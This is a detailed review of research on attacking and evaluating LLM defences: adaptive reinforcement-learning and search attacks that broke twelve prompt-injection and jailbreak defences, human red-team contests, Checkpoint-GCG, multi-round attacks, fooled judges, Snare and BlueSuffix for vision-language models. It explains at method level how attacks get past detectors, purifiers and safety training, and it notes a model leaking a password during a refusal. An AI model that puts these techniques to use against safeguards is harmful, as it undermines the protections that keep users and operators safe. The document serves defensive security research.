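In the reinforcement-learning attack, a language model without safety training writes the inputs. After each try, it receives the system's response and a score, and training makes high-scoring inputs more likely. Progress can be sudden. Against a defence called Data Sentinel, the attacker's early attempts all scored badly, but it then found a few inputs that partly worked and quickly refined them.

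The search attack keeps a pool of earlier attempts and prompts Gemini 2.5 Pro to write new versions of some of them, eight at a time. Another model rates each result from 1 to 10, which distinguishes near misses from other failures. The attack stops if it hasn't succeeded after 800 queries.

The human attackers were more than 500 people who took part in an online contest with $20,000 in prizes. In each of 40 challenges, they had to write text that would make an AI agent carry out a harmful action. They could see the agent's reasoning and actions after each submission. Shorter successful entries scored more points, so they had a reason to keep refining an attack that already worked.

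The automated attackers had more information than most outsiders would. Against Circuit Breakers, as against RPO, the score included the probability the model assigned to the target answer. Against detectors, the search used the detector's verdict and confidence. The contestants saw neither and did not know which defence was running, if any. Nasr and colleagues allow the attacker ample computing power, but 800 queries is far fewer than GCG's 256,000.

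### Results by type of defence

Spotlighting marks untrusted material, for instance with special delimiters, so that the model does not follow instructions inside it. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after that material. StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model to ignore instructions in the data it processes. Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor are detectors, separate programs meant to recognise and block attacks.

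Data Sentinel and MELON rely on a secret. Data Sentinel prompts a model to repeat a hidden key while ignoring the incoming text, and flags the text if the model fails. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless summarising task in place of the user's request. If the agent takes the same action in both runs, MELON flags it as the result of planted instructions.

| Threat | Type of defence | Defence | Attack | Success rate (%) |
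|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | Protective text | RPO | Reinforcement learning, gradients | 98, 96 |
| Jailbreak | Retrained model | Circuit Breakers | Reinforcement learning | 100 |
| Prompt injection | Protective text | Spotlighting | Search | 99 |
| Prompt injection | Protective text | Prompt Sandwiching | Search | 95 |
| Prompt injection | Retrained model | StruQ | Reinforcement learning | 100 |
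| Prompt injection | Retrained model | MetaSecAlign | Search | 96 |
| Prompt injection | Detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Search | 90 to 94 |
| Prompt injection | Detector | PIGuard | Search | 71 |
| Prompt injection | Secret | Data Sentinel | Reinforcement learning | Above 80 |
| Prompt injection | Secret | MELON | Search | 76, or 95 with knowledge of the defence |

MetaSecAlign's developers reported an attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does office tasks while reading material that may contain planted instructions. The search raised that to 96%. The figure for Data Sentinel is the model's accuracy on the attacker's task, which was about as high as with no defence.

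Circuit Breakers, which Zou, Phan and colleagues published in 2024, retrains a model so that starting to write harmful text disrupts the internal activity needed to continue. Nasr and colleagues' attacker succeeded against it on every HarmBench request. They group the defence with those that train on known attacks, although its developers presented it as an alternative to that approach.

*Revisiting JBShield* (2026) reports that Schwinn and Geisler had earlier reached the same 100% success rate on both released Circuit Breakers models. They made only three changes to an attack that the developers had used to test the defence. That attack alters the numbers that represent tokens inside the model, which a chatbot's users cannot do. The attack in the twelve-defence study used ordinary text, so its result matters more for deployed systems, though the attacker used the model's probabilities as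 a guide. As with RPO, Nasr and colleagues give no success rate for the same model without the defence.

They do give such baselines for the AgentDojo tests, which used 80 cases and ran the agent on several models. The next table gives results for two of them. "Fixed" is the success rate of AgentDojo's standard attack text and "search" is that of the adaptive search, both in per cent. "Queries" is the median number of queries before the first success, and "tasks" is the percentage of ordinary tasks that the agent completed.

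| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro: fixed | Search | Queries | Tasks | GPT-5 Mini: fixed | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 100 | 13 | 74 | 0 | 75 |
| Spotlighting | 28 | 99 | 14 | 75 | 0 | 47 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21 | 95 | 14 | 73 | 0 | 69 |
| Protect AI | 15 | 90 | 30 | 39 | 0 | 81 |
| PromptGuard | 26 | 94 | 21 | 72 | 0 | 75 |
| Model Armor | 28 | 90 | 22 | 59 | 0 | 56 |
| PIGuard | 0 | 71 | 46 | 39 | 0 | 49 |
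| MELON | 0 | 89 | 20 | 58 | 0 | 71 |

The standard attack text never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence, while the search succeeded in 75% of cases. Even a defence that did nothing would therefore get a perfect score on the fixed test with that model. On Gemini, Spotlighting hardly changed even the fixed-test result. Excluding GPT-5 Mini, the lowest attack success rate with Spotlighting on the fixed test was 1%, when it was added to MetaSecAlign, which alone already held the rate to 5%.

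PIGuard did best against the search on Gemini, but it cut the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 74% to 39%. Nasr and colleagues doubt that its modest protection would remain if someone tuned it to raise fewer false alarms.

Nasr and colleagues also write that protective text gave no improvement over the undefended model. That fits the results for Gemini but not for GPT-5 Mini, where Spotlighting lowered the attack success rate from 75% to 47%. With 80 cases, sampling error alone is unlikely to produce such a gap, although repeated runs of the search vary a lot. They believe a larger budget would break GPT-5 Mini too, but did not test this.

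### How far the results reach

Nasr and colleagues warn that the success rates don't reliably show which defences are stronger. They mostly tested each defence as its original paper had, so the benchmarks, models and goals differ. An attack on StruQ succeeded if the model printed a chosen phrase, whereas an attack on MetaSecAlign had to make an agent take a harmful action.

For each defence, the researchers chose the attack they thought most likely to work. One successful attack is enough to show that a defence failed, but this choice means the lower attack success rates, such as 71% against PIGuard, may reflect the limits of one search run rather than the strength of the defence.

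The researchers did not choose the twelve defences at random. They left out designs that fix the agent's plan before it reads any untrusted text, because planted instructions could not change the plan and the attack would have failed in most cases. The study therefore does not show that every published defence fails, although these designs suit only some tasks and have no obvious equivalent for jailbreaks, where the harmful request comes from the user.

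Defenders can reply that no security measure is absolute and that making attacks harder is worthwhile. Nasr and colleagues answer that they were asking whether the defences work, not how hard they are to break, and they leave the efficiency of attacks to future research. They accept that detectors are a useful but limited part of a larger system, because detectors are easy to install and stop some unskilled or opportunistic attackers.

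That is a fair answer to a paper that claims its defence is robust, but the query counts are more helpful to an operator who wants to know what a defence adds. On Gemini, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching added one query to the median successful search, and PIGuard added 33. These medians leave out searches that never succeeded, so they understate the effort needed to beat PIGuard in particular. An operator who suspended accounts after a few flagged messages might make even 46 queries hard to send, but that would do little against an attacker who can rehearse on another account or on a private copy of the same system.

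### People against programs

The contest and the search overlapped on 29 scenarios, each pairing a defence with a model and task. The search succeeded in 69% of them, while in every scenario at least one contestant succeeded.

This comparison favours the humans because it counts hundreds of people as a single attacker, while the search had one run and no restarts. Three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, only slightly more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. Contestants also chose how much effort to put into each scenario. The results support using human testers alongside automated attacks, but they do not show that a typical skilled person does better than a program.

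The contest also shows that a defence can be broken even when very few submissions succeed. When MELON protected one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.4% of submissions succeeded, compared with 11.1% without it. The rate for another version with MELON was 0.0%, presumably because it was rounded down, since Nasr and colleagues report that contestants beat every challenge.

With other defences, the share of successful submissions sometimes rose. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, it went from 28.8% to 43.7% with Spotlighting and from 9.3% to 23.8% with PromptGuard. The share depends on who entered each challenge and how often they resubmitted attacks that already worked, so these increases don't show that the defences helped the attackers.

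### When a failed attack means something

An attack can fail because the defence is strong or because the attack is weak. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) faced this problem in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, shortly before GCG appeared. The best text attacks of the time made the safety-trained model Vicuna produce toxic words in at most 8% of cases. To find out why, the researchers built test problems that they knew had solutions.

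The researchers took openings from Wikipedia, placed huge numbers of short token sequences in front of each one and recorded the next token from GPT-2, a small older model. They kept the cases where a sequence produced a token with a probability of about one in a million. An attack passed if it found any sequence that produced the same token. ARCA, the better of the two attacks, passed 11.1% of the tests. When it could use ten times as many tokens, it passed 30.6%.

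Since a solution always existed, every failure was due to a weakness in the attack. Carlini and colleagues concluded that the low success rates on Vicuna were weak evidence of its robustness. They conjectured that a better attack would break such models, and GCG did so within months.

Their test can expose a weak attack, but passing it does not show that an attack is strong. An attack might pass on GPT-2 and still fail on a defended model for reasons unrelated to the defence. A simpler check is to run the attack on the same model with the defence off. The RPO paper's GCG test on Llama-2 failed this check.

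An attack that works well on undefended models may work poorly against a particular defence. The HarmBench team trained the model R2D2 against GCG, and GCG succeeded on only 6% of requests to it. In *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2025) first tried their usual combination of template and random search, which other papers call PRS, and it succeeded on 12%.

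Andriushchenko and colleagues then reasoned that R2D2 had learned to refuse one layout, a request followed by a suffix. A template with a different layout, built around an example for the model to imitate, succeeded on 90% of 50 requests without any search, and random search raised that to 100%. The same template was less effective on other models such as Llama-2. If they had stopped after their first method, they could have reported that R2D2 withstood an attack that broke almost everything else.

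Running a standard attack for longer may not make it much more successful either. *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users* (Yang, Stevanoski and colleagues, 2025) tested SecAlign, the predecessor of MetaSecAlign. GCG with its default 500 steps made the defended Llama-3-8B print the attacker's chosen word in 6% of cases, and many more steps raised the figure only slightly.

A better starting point made the search more successful. Developers usually save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. Yang and colleagues found a suffix that worked on an early checkpoint, before the training had taken full effect, and used it to start the search on the next one. They repeated this up to the finished model. This method, which they call Checkpoint-GCG, had success rates of up to 96% against SecAlign and 100% against StruQ, on 50 samples for each model.

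Outsiders don't have the checkpoints, so Yang and colleagues ran two further experiments to test whether the attack was realistic. In the first, they made substitute checkpoints by blending the weights of the undefended and defended models, and succeeded on 90% of 20 samples with about 1,200 steps each. In the second, they took a single suffix from one defended Llama model and tried it on a related model that Meta had released separately. It worked 63.9% of the time without any access to that model's weights. Suffixes from two unrelated model families never worked on it, so the danger is greatest for models that are closely related to ones with public weights.

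The best available attacks also get stronger over time. *Claudini* (2026) describes AI agents that wrote and tested new suffix-search programs, starting from more than 30 published ones. The agents developed their best program on small, unrelated models, where the goal was only to make the model output random strings of tokens. That program made the 70-billion-parameter version of MetaSecAlign print the chosen word for all 50 test instructions, while the best earlier program succeeded on 82% even after extensive tuning. Most of the gain came from recombining known ideas and adjusting settings. The paper argues that such automated search should be the minimum test for a new defence. This is a sensible minimum when the tester has the model's weights, but it would not find the fluent attacks that broke most of the twelve defences.

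### Attempts that build on one another

*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) measured how much repeated attempts matter. Three language models attacked and three defended in 21 scenarios, mostly involving prompt injection or leaking secrets. The attacker had up to 15 rounds and saw the results of earlier ones, while the defender started afresh each round.

| Defending model | Success in round 1 (%) | Success within 15 rounds (%) |
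|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0 | 7.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0 | 9.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0 | 16.8 |

Jain, Hartmann and Li's abstract for ICML 2026 gives slightly higher 15-round figures, from 8.3% to 19.0%. All three models would have looked nearly perfect in a benchmark that stopped after one attempt. The success rate was still rising at round 15, where the researchers stopped to save computation.

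Yang and colleagues estimate the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts, which they call success@$k$, with the usual formula $1-(1-p)^k$, where $p$ is the success rate of a single attempt. At the 0.4% rate from the MELON contest, 500 submissions would have an 87% chance of at least one success. The formula assumes that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. Real attempts may not be, and the formula can then overestimate or underestimate the chance.

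The formula overestimates the success rate when some requests are much harder to jailbreak than others. Suppose each attempt has a 20% chance of success on half of all requests and no chance on the other half. The average is 10%, for which the formula gives 88% success after 20 attempts. The true figure is 49%, because repeated attempts only help with the first half.

The formula's figure is too low if the attacker learns from failures. In a separate experiment on three scenarios, Jain, Hartmann and Li let some attackers see their earlier attempts and the defender's replies, while others started from scratch each time. Both groups had 15 attempts. The attackers that could see their earlier attempts won 13 of 36 contests, and the others won none.

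This comparison is better evidence of learning than the table is. Each model defended in 315 contests, and zero successes in 315 first rounds is statistically compatible with a success rate of almost 1% per attempt. At that rate, the chance of at least one success in 15 independent attempts is about 13%, which is higher than the 7.9% and 9.5% in the table. Repetition alone could therefore explain those two results.

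Memory can help the defender too. When the defending model had access to the earlier rounds, the attackers' success rate fell from 57.4% to 31.5%. This is useful only if attackers cannot start a new conversation, and most chatbots let them.

The same researchers saved 62 successful sequences of attack messages and replayed each one three times against every model. The sequences worked again in 67% of trials on the model they had originally beaten and in 12% of trials on the other two. A fixed set of attacks gathered on other models would therefore miss many weaknesses that a new attacker could find.

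### Judges that attackers can fool

Allowing more attempts makes a defence test more demanding, but it also makes the test more likely to record a jailbreak that never happened. If the judge wrongly accepts 1% of harmless responses, and its errors are independent, an attacker who makes 100 failed attempts has a 63% chance of at least one false success.

Andriushchenko and colleagues report a 100% success rate on Claude 2.1 after up to 100 restarts. When they read the responses, they found that GPT-4, their judge, had wrongly counted around 20% of them as successful. On other models, the error rate was below 5%. They add that even a response with the judge's top score may be of little practical use to an attacker.

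An attacker that optimises against a score may learn to exploit the score itself. In the tests of StruQ, Nasr and colleagues at one point let the attacker choose the phrase the model had to print. The attacker found that repeating a string many times made the model likely to echo it, which earned a high score but revealed nothing about the defence. The HarmBench classifier, which was part of the score for RPO and Circuit Breakers, is a neural network that an attacker could fool in a similar way. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked all successful attacks by hand. In the contest, human judges also settled appeals where AgentDojo's automatic check had gone wrong.

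Exact rules also produce errors. Jain, Hartmann and Li note that their output checks could miss a secret revealed during a refusal. Such a leak occurred in one contest, when Claude Opus 4.6 declined to give out a password but then included it in an explanation of how to format a database connection.

### Snare and untraceable jailbreaks

A paper can also report a lower attack success rate by narrowing what counts as a success. In *Snare*, Du, Fang and colleagues (2026) lightly retrain a model so that suffix searches drift towards 100 rare "trap" tokens. They intend each search either to get stuck or to end with a suffix containing some of these tokens, which a simple program can recognise. They count an attack as successful only if it produces a harmful answer without leaving recognisable trap tokens in the suffix.

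With the Snare defence in place, five suffix attacks on three models produced 124 jailbreaks in 1,500 attempts, an ordinary success rate of 8.27%. The tracing program caught 109 of them, and counting only the rest lowers the rate to 1%, compared with 53% without a defence. Du and colleagues compare this 1% with the ordinary success rates of twelve other defences and conclude that Snare matches the best classifiers, but its ordinary rate of 8.27% would put it well behind them.

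The appropriate figure depends on when the operator checks for the trap tokens. A check before the model answers acts as a filter and stops the traced attacks, but by the time a later check runs, the user already has the harmful answer. Filtering would be practical on two of the models, where the check flagged 0.2% of harmless inputs, but on Vicuna it flagged 5%.

The program traced 88% of the jailbreaks overall, largely because it traced all 91 from one attack. It traced 18 of the 33 from the other four attacks.

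Snare also exploits flaws in how attackers judge success, by training the model to give harmless answers that don't sound like refusals. AutoDAN counts any response without a refusal phrase as a success, so it stops too early. On two of the three models, it counted every failed attack as a success. An attacker who reads the answers would notice the error and continue.

Du and colleagues tested adaptive attacks. They gave GCG a list of the trap tokens, penalised it for using them and let it run for up to 4,000 steps, eight times the default, but it never succeeded. However, they used only GCG, on one model, where ordinary GCG had already failed completely against Snare. The attack by Andriushchenko and colleagues would have been a better place to start, because it had produced untraceable jailbreaks on 5% of requests to the same model without any adaptation. Du and colleagues describe the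 defended model's loss as rugged, with the search repeatedly changing direction. Checkpoint-GCG overcomes this sort of obstacle. Since Snare is a small addition to a public model, a tester could make the intermediate versions Checkpoint-GCG needs by switching Snare on gradually.

### Adaptive tests in later papers

Several months before the twelve-defence study, *PromptArmor* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reported that adaptive attacks succeeded 0.34% of the time against a defence that asks a language model to find and delete planted instructions. The test used one existing program that generates attack templates from feedback. With the defence off, the five best templates it had found against the defended agent worked in 37% of cases, while templates made for the undefended agent worked in 70%. The program had apparently found weaker attacks rather than ones suited to the defence. Nasr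 and colleagues cite this paper among those that applied a generic attack without adapting it.

*Revisiting JBShield* (2026) calls adaptive evaluation a prerequisite for credible safety claims and tests its own new defence this way. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares each defence's worst result under fixed attacks with its worst result under attacks that learn from the defended system. Reporting the worst result is better than averaging, because weak attacks can lower the average success rate and hide the success of a stronger one.

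*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) considers newer defences that check or restrict an agent's actions instead of trying to recognise bad text. As of June 2026, it was still unknown whether these defences would withstand a strong, optimised attack. The paper proposes a test in which the attacker knows the defence's policy and may try to trick the user into approving a harmful action. The test would measure how many attacks succeed, how many ordinary tasks the system still completes, and how often it asks the user for approval.

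## BlueSuffix: cleaned images, rewritten text and a protective suffix

An attacker can target a vision-language model through images, text or both. *BlueSuffix* (Zhao, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a defence that cleans the image, rewrites the request and adds a protective suffix before the input reaches the model. It does not need the model's weights, so a developer can use it with a closed model such as Google's Gemini. In the paper's main tests, four of the five attacks had a success rate of 0.00% on every model.

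### The three parts

For images, BlueSuffix uses DiffPure, a purifier from 2022. DiffPure relies on a diffusion model, a program trained to turn noise into pictures by removing a little noise at a time. It first adds noise to the incoming picture in small steps,

$$x_s=\sqrt{\alpha_s}\,x_{s-1}+\sqrt{1-\alpha_s}\;\eta,$$

where $x_0$ is the incoming picture, $\eta$ is fresh random noise and $\alpha_s$ controls how much of it goes in at step $s$. The diffusion model then removes the noise step by step. The noise is meant to swamp the attacker's small pixel changes, so that the model restores only what an ordinary picture would contain. As Lee and Kim (2023) explain in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, too little noise leaves the attack in place and too much destroys the picture's content.

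The second part is a language model, either GPT-4o or the open Llama-3-8B-Instruct, that rewrites the request. Zhao and colleagues say that it keeps the original meaning, but its instructions also require it to decide first whether the question could hide a risk. If not, it returns the text unchanged. Otherwise, it must write a version that another model will more easily recognise as dangerous and refuse. The rewriter is therefore partly a detector, although the paper presents BlueSuffix as an alternative to detection.

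The third part is GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, which reads the rewritten request and writes a short suffix for it. RPO attaches the same string to every message, while this generator writes a new one each time. Zhao and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\pi(\cdot\mid\hat{x}_t)}\Big[R(y)-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid\hat{x}_t)\,\big\|\,\pi^{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid\hat{x}_t)\big)\Big].$$

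Here $\hat{x}_t$ is the rewritten request, $\pi$ is the generator, $z$ is the suffix it generates and $y$ is the protected model's answer. The reward $R(y)$ is 1 if GPT-4o labels the answer harmless and 0 if not. The penalty $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the generator's word probabilities have moved from those of the original GPT-2, $\pi^{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets the penalty's weight. Without the penalty, the generator could learn to output a single string that always gets the reward.

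The reward does not measure usefulness, and the penalty restrains only the suffix's wording. Because all the training prompts were jailbreaks, a suffix that made the model refuse everything would earn the maximum reward.

The paper also claims that the generator exploits information from both image and text. In use, though, the generator reads only text, and the image influenced it only during training, through the model's answers. As evidence, Zhao and colleagues estimated the mutual information between inputs and answers, which measures how much one tells about the other. On 50 prompts, it rose from 4.37 to 4.47 when they counted the suffix among the inputs. But for any inputs $X$, suffix $S$ and answer $Y$,

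$$I(X,S;Y)=I(X;Y)+I(S;Y\mid X)\;\ge\; I(X;Y),$$

so adding the suffix can never lower the true value, whatever the suffix contains. The small rise is what one would expect from almost any text.

### BAP and the main results

Zhao and colleagues trained the generator on prompts from BAP (Bi-Modal Adversarial Prompt), an attack that changes both image and text. Ying, Liu and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Jailbreak Vision Language Models via Bi-Modal Adversarial Prompt*. BAP starts with the picture $x_v$ and looks for a changed version $x_v^*$ that makes the model likely to produce a set of agreeable sentences $y_1,\dots,y_m$, with no text prompt at all:

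$$\max_{x_v^*}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\log p(y_j\mid x_v^*)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|x_v^*-x_v\|_\infty\le \tfrac{32}{255}.$$

Each pixel can change by up to 32 brightness levels, four times the typical bound in older work on image classifiers. The search takes 3,000 gradient steps. Because the sentences mention no particular harm, the attacker can reuse the picture for any request. ChatGPT then revises the request for up to five rounds using the model's replies, much as PAIR does.

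On the open model MiniGPT-4, BAP raised the average success rate over the 13 topics of MM-SafetyBench from 37.4% to 68.2%. That average understates the attack's effect, because the model already answered about 90% of requests for financial or health advice. The rate for illegal activity rose from 2.1% to 59.0%.

The next table gives the main results for BlueSuffix, as attack success rates in per cent without and with the defence. VAA and ImgJP are other attacks that optimise a picture. The Gemini model is 1.5 Flash. Where a range appears, the pictures came from three different open models.

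| Attack | Requests | LLaVA-1.5-7B | MiniGPT-4 | InstructBLIP | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAA (image) | 40 | 57.5 → 0 | 47.5 → 0 | 42.5 → 0 | 2.5–10 → 0 |
| ImgJP (image) | 100 | 75 → 0 | 66 → 0 | 45 → 0 | 8 → 0 |
| GCG (text) | 100 | 60 → 0 | 46 → 0 | 58 → 0 | 7 → 0 |
| AutoDAN (text) | 100 | 80 → 0 | 59 → 0 | 60 → 0 | 8 → 0 |
| BAP (both) | 1,680 | 61.0 → 4.7 | 62.3 → 9.4 | 58.5 → 6.8 | 41 → 0.3–0.5 |

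These reductions are large, and on the open models they clearly exceed those of simpler defences. For example, DiffPure combined with an optimised safety instruction still let through 19% of ImgJP attacks and 11.8% of BAP attacks on LLaVA.

The zero success rates for GCG, AutoDAN and the image attacks are in one respect more impressive than the BAP result, because the generator never trained on those attacks. It did train on BAP prompts covering the same 13 topics as the BAP test, and the paper does not describe keeping the training and test questions separate. The rewriter's instructions also include looking for "Contextual Deception" and "Semantic Rephrasing", two strategies that BAP suggests to ChatGPT.

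In these experiments, GPT-4o rewrote the prompts, supplied the training reward and judged the final answers. The generator was therefore trained for about 300 rounds on rewards from the same model that later scored it. This is a milder case of using a benchmark's judge as the filter. A second judge or a human review of some answers would have helped to identify those that only GPT-4o rates as harmless.

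### How much a zero can hide

If an attack succeeds with probability $p$ on each of $n$ independent attempts, the chance of seeing no success at all is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}.$$

The bound is 7.2% for the 40 requests in the VAA test and 3.0% for the 100 requests in each of the other three. (Dividing 3 by $n$ gives nearly the same answer.) A result of 0.00% for VAA is therefore compatible with a true rate of one success in 14 attempts, so the two decimal places are misleading.

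The 18 zeros in the paper's table cover 1,440 attempts, but these are far from independent because the same 40 or 100 requests recur across models and attacks. If the rewriter handles a request well on one model, it will probably do so on the next. Pooling all the attempts to get a bound of 0.2% would wrongly treat them as independent.

The bound also applies only to attempts drawn from the same lists of requests and the same attack programs as the test, with the attacks not adapted to the defence. Zhao and colleagues also showed how much the list matters by trying the 2,000 harmful queries in RedTeam-2K, both with BAP and as plain questions with an ordinary picture. The figures are again success rates in per cent.

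| Model | Plain, no defence | Plain, BlueSuffix | BAP, no defence | BAP, BlueSuffix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 33.8 | 8.0 | 80.2 | 7.1 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 29.2 | 17.0 | 82.2 | 14.9 |
| InstructBLIP | 30.1 | 10.1 | 77.1 | 9.6 |

With BlueSuffix on, plain harmful requests succeeded at least as often as BAP attacks. The defence removes nearly all of the advantage that BAP gives an attacker. However, MiniGPT-4 still answered one in six of the plain requests, so its zero success rates on AdvBench and the 40 VAA instructions don't hold for a broader list. The requests that still succeed may be ones that neither the rewriter nor the model recognises as harmful.

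### Images made for another model

An attacker cannot compute gradients on Gemini, a closed model, so Zhao and colleagues optimised the VAA pictures on LLaVA, MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP and then showed them to Gemini. Without any defence, the pictures succeeded on one, four and two of the 40 requests. Even a drop from four to zero would arise by chance about one time in nine. With DiffPure alone, the count was also zero in all three cases. With DiffPure and a safety instruction, it was five in one case where it had been four without any defence.

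The pictures may have contributed nothing. Three of the same authors, Zhao, Zheng and Ma (2025), report in *Defense-to-Attack* that Gemini complied with 5% of these 40 requests when they came with an ordinary picture. It complied with 2% of the AdvBench requests with an ordinary picture and 8% with ImgJP.

This fits the most thorough study of the question, *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024), which used more than 40 open models. Each optimised image jailbroke the model it was made for within 500 gradient steps and worked for many different requests. It had almost no effect on other models, even those with the same image encoder or language model. Optimising one image against eight models at once took about as many steps as attacking one, and the resulting image jailbroke all eight but none outside the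 group.

In these tests, pictures transferred only between near-copies of a model. When two models had started from identical weights and one had seen some extra training data, a picture made for one raised the other's score for harmful, useful answers from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on its original target. Further training of the same model gradually weakened the effect. Pictures optimised on eight close relatives of a target worked almost as well as a direct attack, except on a relative trained in two stages instead of one. Schaeffer and colleagues stress that their failed attempts do not prove that transfer is impossible.

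*Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes UltraBreak, which made transfer work much better. Cui, Li and colleagues suspected that earlier pictures overfitted to tiny pixel details and exact target words. UltraBreak therefore shifts, rotates and resizes the picture at random during the search, and it penalises sharp differences between neighbouring pixels. It also rewards answers whose meaning is close to the target, whereas earlier attacks required particular tokens. The finished picture contains shapes that resemble letters.

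Cui and colleagues optimised a single picture on one 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. On five other open models, it succeeded on 52.2% of AdvBench requests on average, compared with 6.0% for plain requests. Part of the gain came from a template they put around each request. On another benchmark, SafeBench, the template alone averaged 40.8% on four models, and adding the picture raised this to 71.8%. The picture's contribution ranged from 58 percentage points on one model to slightly below zero on LLaVA-1.6, where the template alone was enough.

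The evidence for closed models is weaker. The average attack success rate across small versions of GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 3 rose from 20.0% to 32.3%, on a set of roughly 50 requests that left out the most harmful ones. Even so, testing BlueSuffix on Gemini with UltraBreak's pictures would be more informative than testing it with pictures that barely worked without the defence. A pattern that survives rotation, resizing and smoothing may also survive a purifier better than fine noise does, though the main UltraBreak experiments did not test this.

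BAP was the only attack in the BlueSuffix tests that did well on undefended Gemini, with a success rate of about 41%. DiffPure alone cut that to between 1.4% and 2.7%, and a safety instruction alone cut it to about 2%. Such a large effect from cleaning the image is odd if images hardly transfer. One possible explanation is that BAP tries up to five texts and stops at the first that works. The undefended figure would then count prompts selected because they had succeeded, while the defended figure would count one new try with each of them. Resending the same prompts to Gemini with no defence would settle this, but the paper reports no such check. In any case, much simpler defences achieved most of BlueSuffix's improvement on Gemini.

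### Which parts do the work

To measure each part's contribution, Zhao and colleagues switched parts off on LLaVA, MiniGPT-4 and Gemini and ran the BAP attack again. The rewriter and the suffix generator gave similar protection on their own, and together they lowered the attack's success rate substantially further. The rewriter protected less well with the image purifier than with the suffix generator, so the suffix appears to matter more than the cleaned image.

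They also found that the rewriter alone sometimes turned a jailbreak into a more detailed version that worked better than the original, even with the image purifier running. Replacing GPT-4o with Llama as the rewriter made little difference on LLaVA (5.0% against 4.7%) and helped on MiniGPT-4 (6.2% against 9.4%), so an operator doesn't have to send users' messages to another company.

For harmless use, the paper reports a pass rate, the share of prompts that GPT-4o judges the model to have answered properly. On 500 ordinary instructions from AlpacaEval, each paired with a harmless image, LLaVA's pass rate was 81.6% without a defence, 78.0% with BlueSuffix and 74.8% with the safety instruction alone. BlueSuffix's loss of 3.6 percentage points is modest and could partly be sampling error.

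However, AlpacaEval is an easy test for this defence. Few of its instructions sound dangerous, so the rewriter should return most of them unchanged. A fairer test of over-refusal would use harmless questions about medicines, chemicals or crime. AlpacaEval was also written for text-only models, so the answers seldom depend on the picture. Scores would hardly change even if the purifier made the picture unreadable.

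### The adaptive test

Zhao and colleagues also tested BlueSuffix against an adaptive attacker who knows every component, including the trained suffix generator. The attacker runs BAP again on the cleaned image and rewritten text that BlueSuffix produces, then submits the result for a second pass through BlueSuffix. On LLaVA, the average attack success rate rose from 4.65% to 5.64%.

The percentages by topic correspond to 75 successes in 1,680 attempts before and 90 after. That difference could easily be chance, and on three topics the adaptive attack did worse. The attack gained almost nothing from its supposed knowledge, and the description of the procedure suggests why. It left several things unoptimised:

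- BAP computes its gradients through LLaVA alone. The attacker adds fresh pixel changes to a cleaned picture, and the purifier then removes them as it removed the first set. The attacker never searches for changes that survive purification, or averages over the purifier's random noise.
- Nothing in the search looks for wording that the rewriter would consider safe and return unchanged, or for wording that still works after rewriting. In the Purple Problem, Kim and colleagues got past a paraphraser by taking its behaviour into account.
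- The attacker is supposed to have the suffix generator but never uses it. A search could have tried each candidate prompt with sample suffixes attached and kept those that still worked.
- The attack stays within BAP's usual method and reports no larger budget, although BAP is the attack that the generator trained against.

The test also covers only images without words, although MM-SafetyBench supplies pictures that contain them and these are among the easiest image jailbreaks to make. Both text components receive only the typed request. If the harmful phrase is in the picture, the typed part can look harmless, and the image purifier would probably leave the letters legible. BlueSuffix might still resist, since the suffix may make the model more cautious in general, but the paper has no evidence either way.

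### Diffusion purifiers in image classification

Researchers had already learned how misleading a weak adaptive test of DiffPure can be. They score a defended classifier by its robust accuracy, the share of images it still labels correctly under attack. To get through the purifier, an attacker needs the gradient of the whole chain, from the input image through every denoising step to the classifier's output. Storing all those steps usually takes too much memory, so early tests used shortcuts.

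One shortcut, BPDA, runs the purifier normally but substitutes a simpler function for it when computing gradients. Another, the adjoint method, reconstructs the gradient with a numerical solver, whose errors can send the attack in the wrong direction. Lee and Kim used a stand-in purifier with fewer denoising steps so they could compute gradients directly. At each of 200 attack steps, they averaged the gradient over 20 random runs of the purifier.

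On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, DiffPure's robust accuracy was 81.5% under BPDA, 74.4% with adjoint gradients and 46.8% under Lee and Kim's attack. The defence and the limit on pixel changes were the same each time. The robust accuracy of GDMP, a second diffusion purifier, fell from 75.6% to 24.1%. *DiffAttack* (2023) used a different method and also reduced this kind of purifier's robust accuracy to 46.9%, from 70.6% under the adaptive attack that DiffPure's developers had used. *ADBM* (2024) computes the full gradient, recalculating intermediate steps to save memory, and also uses many random runs.

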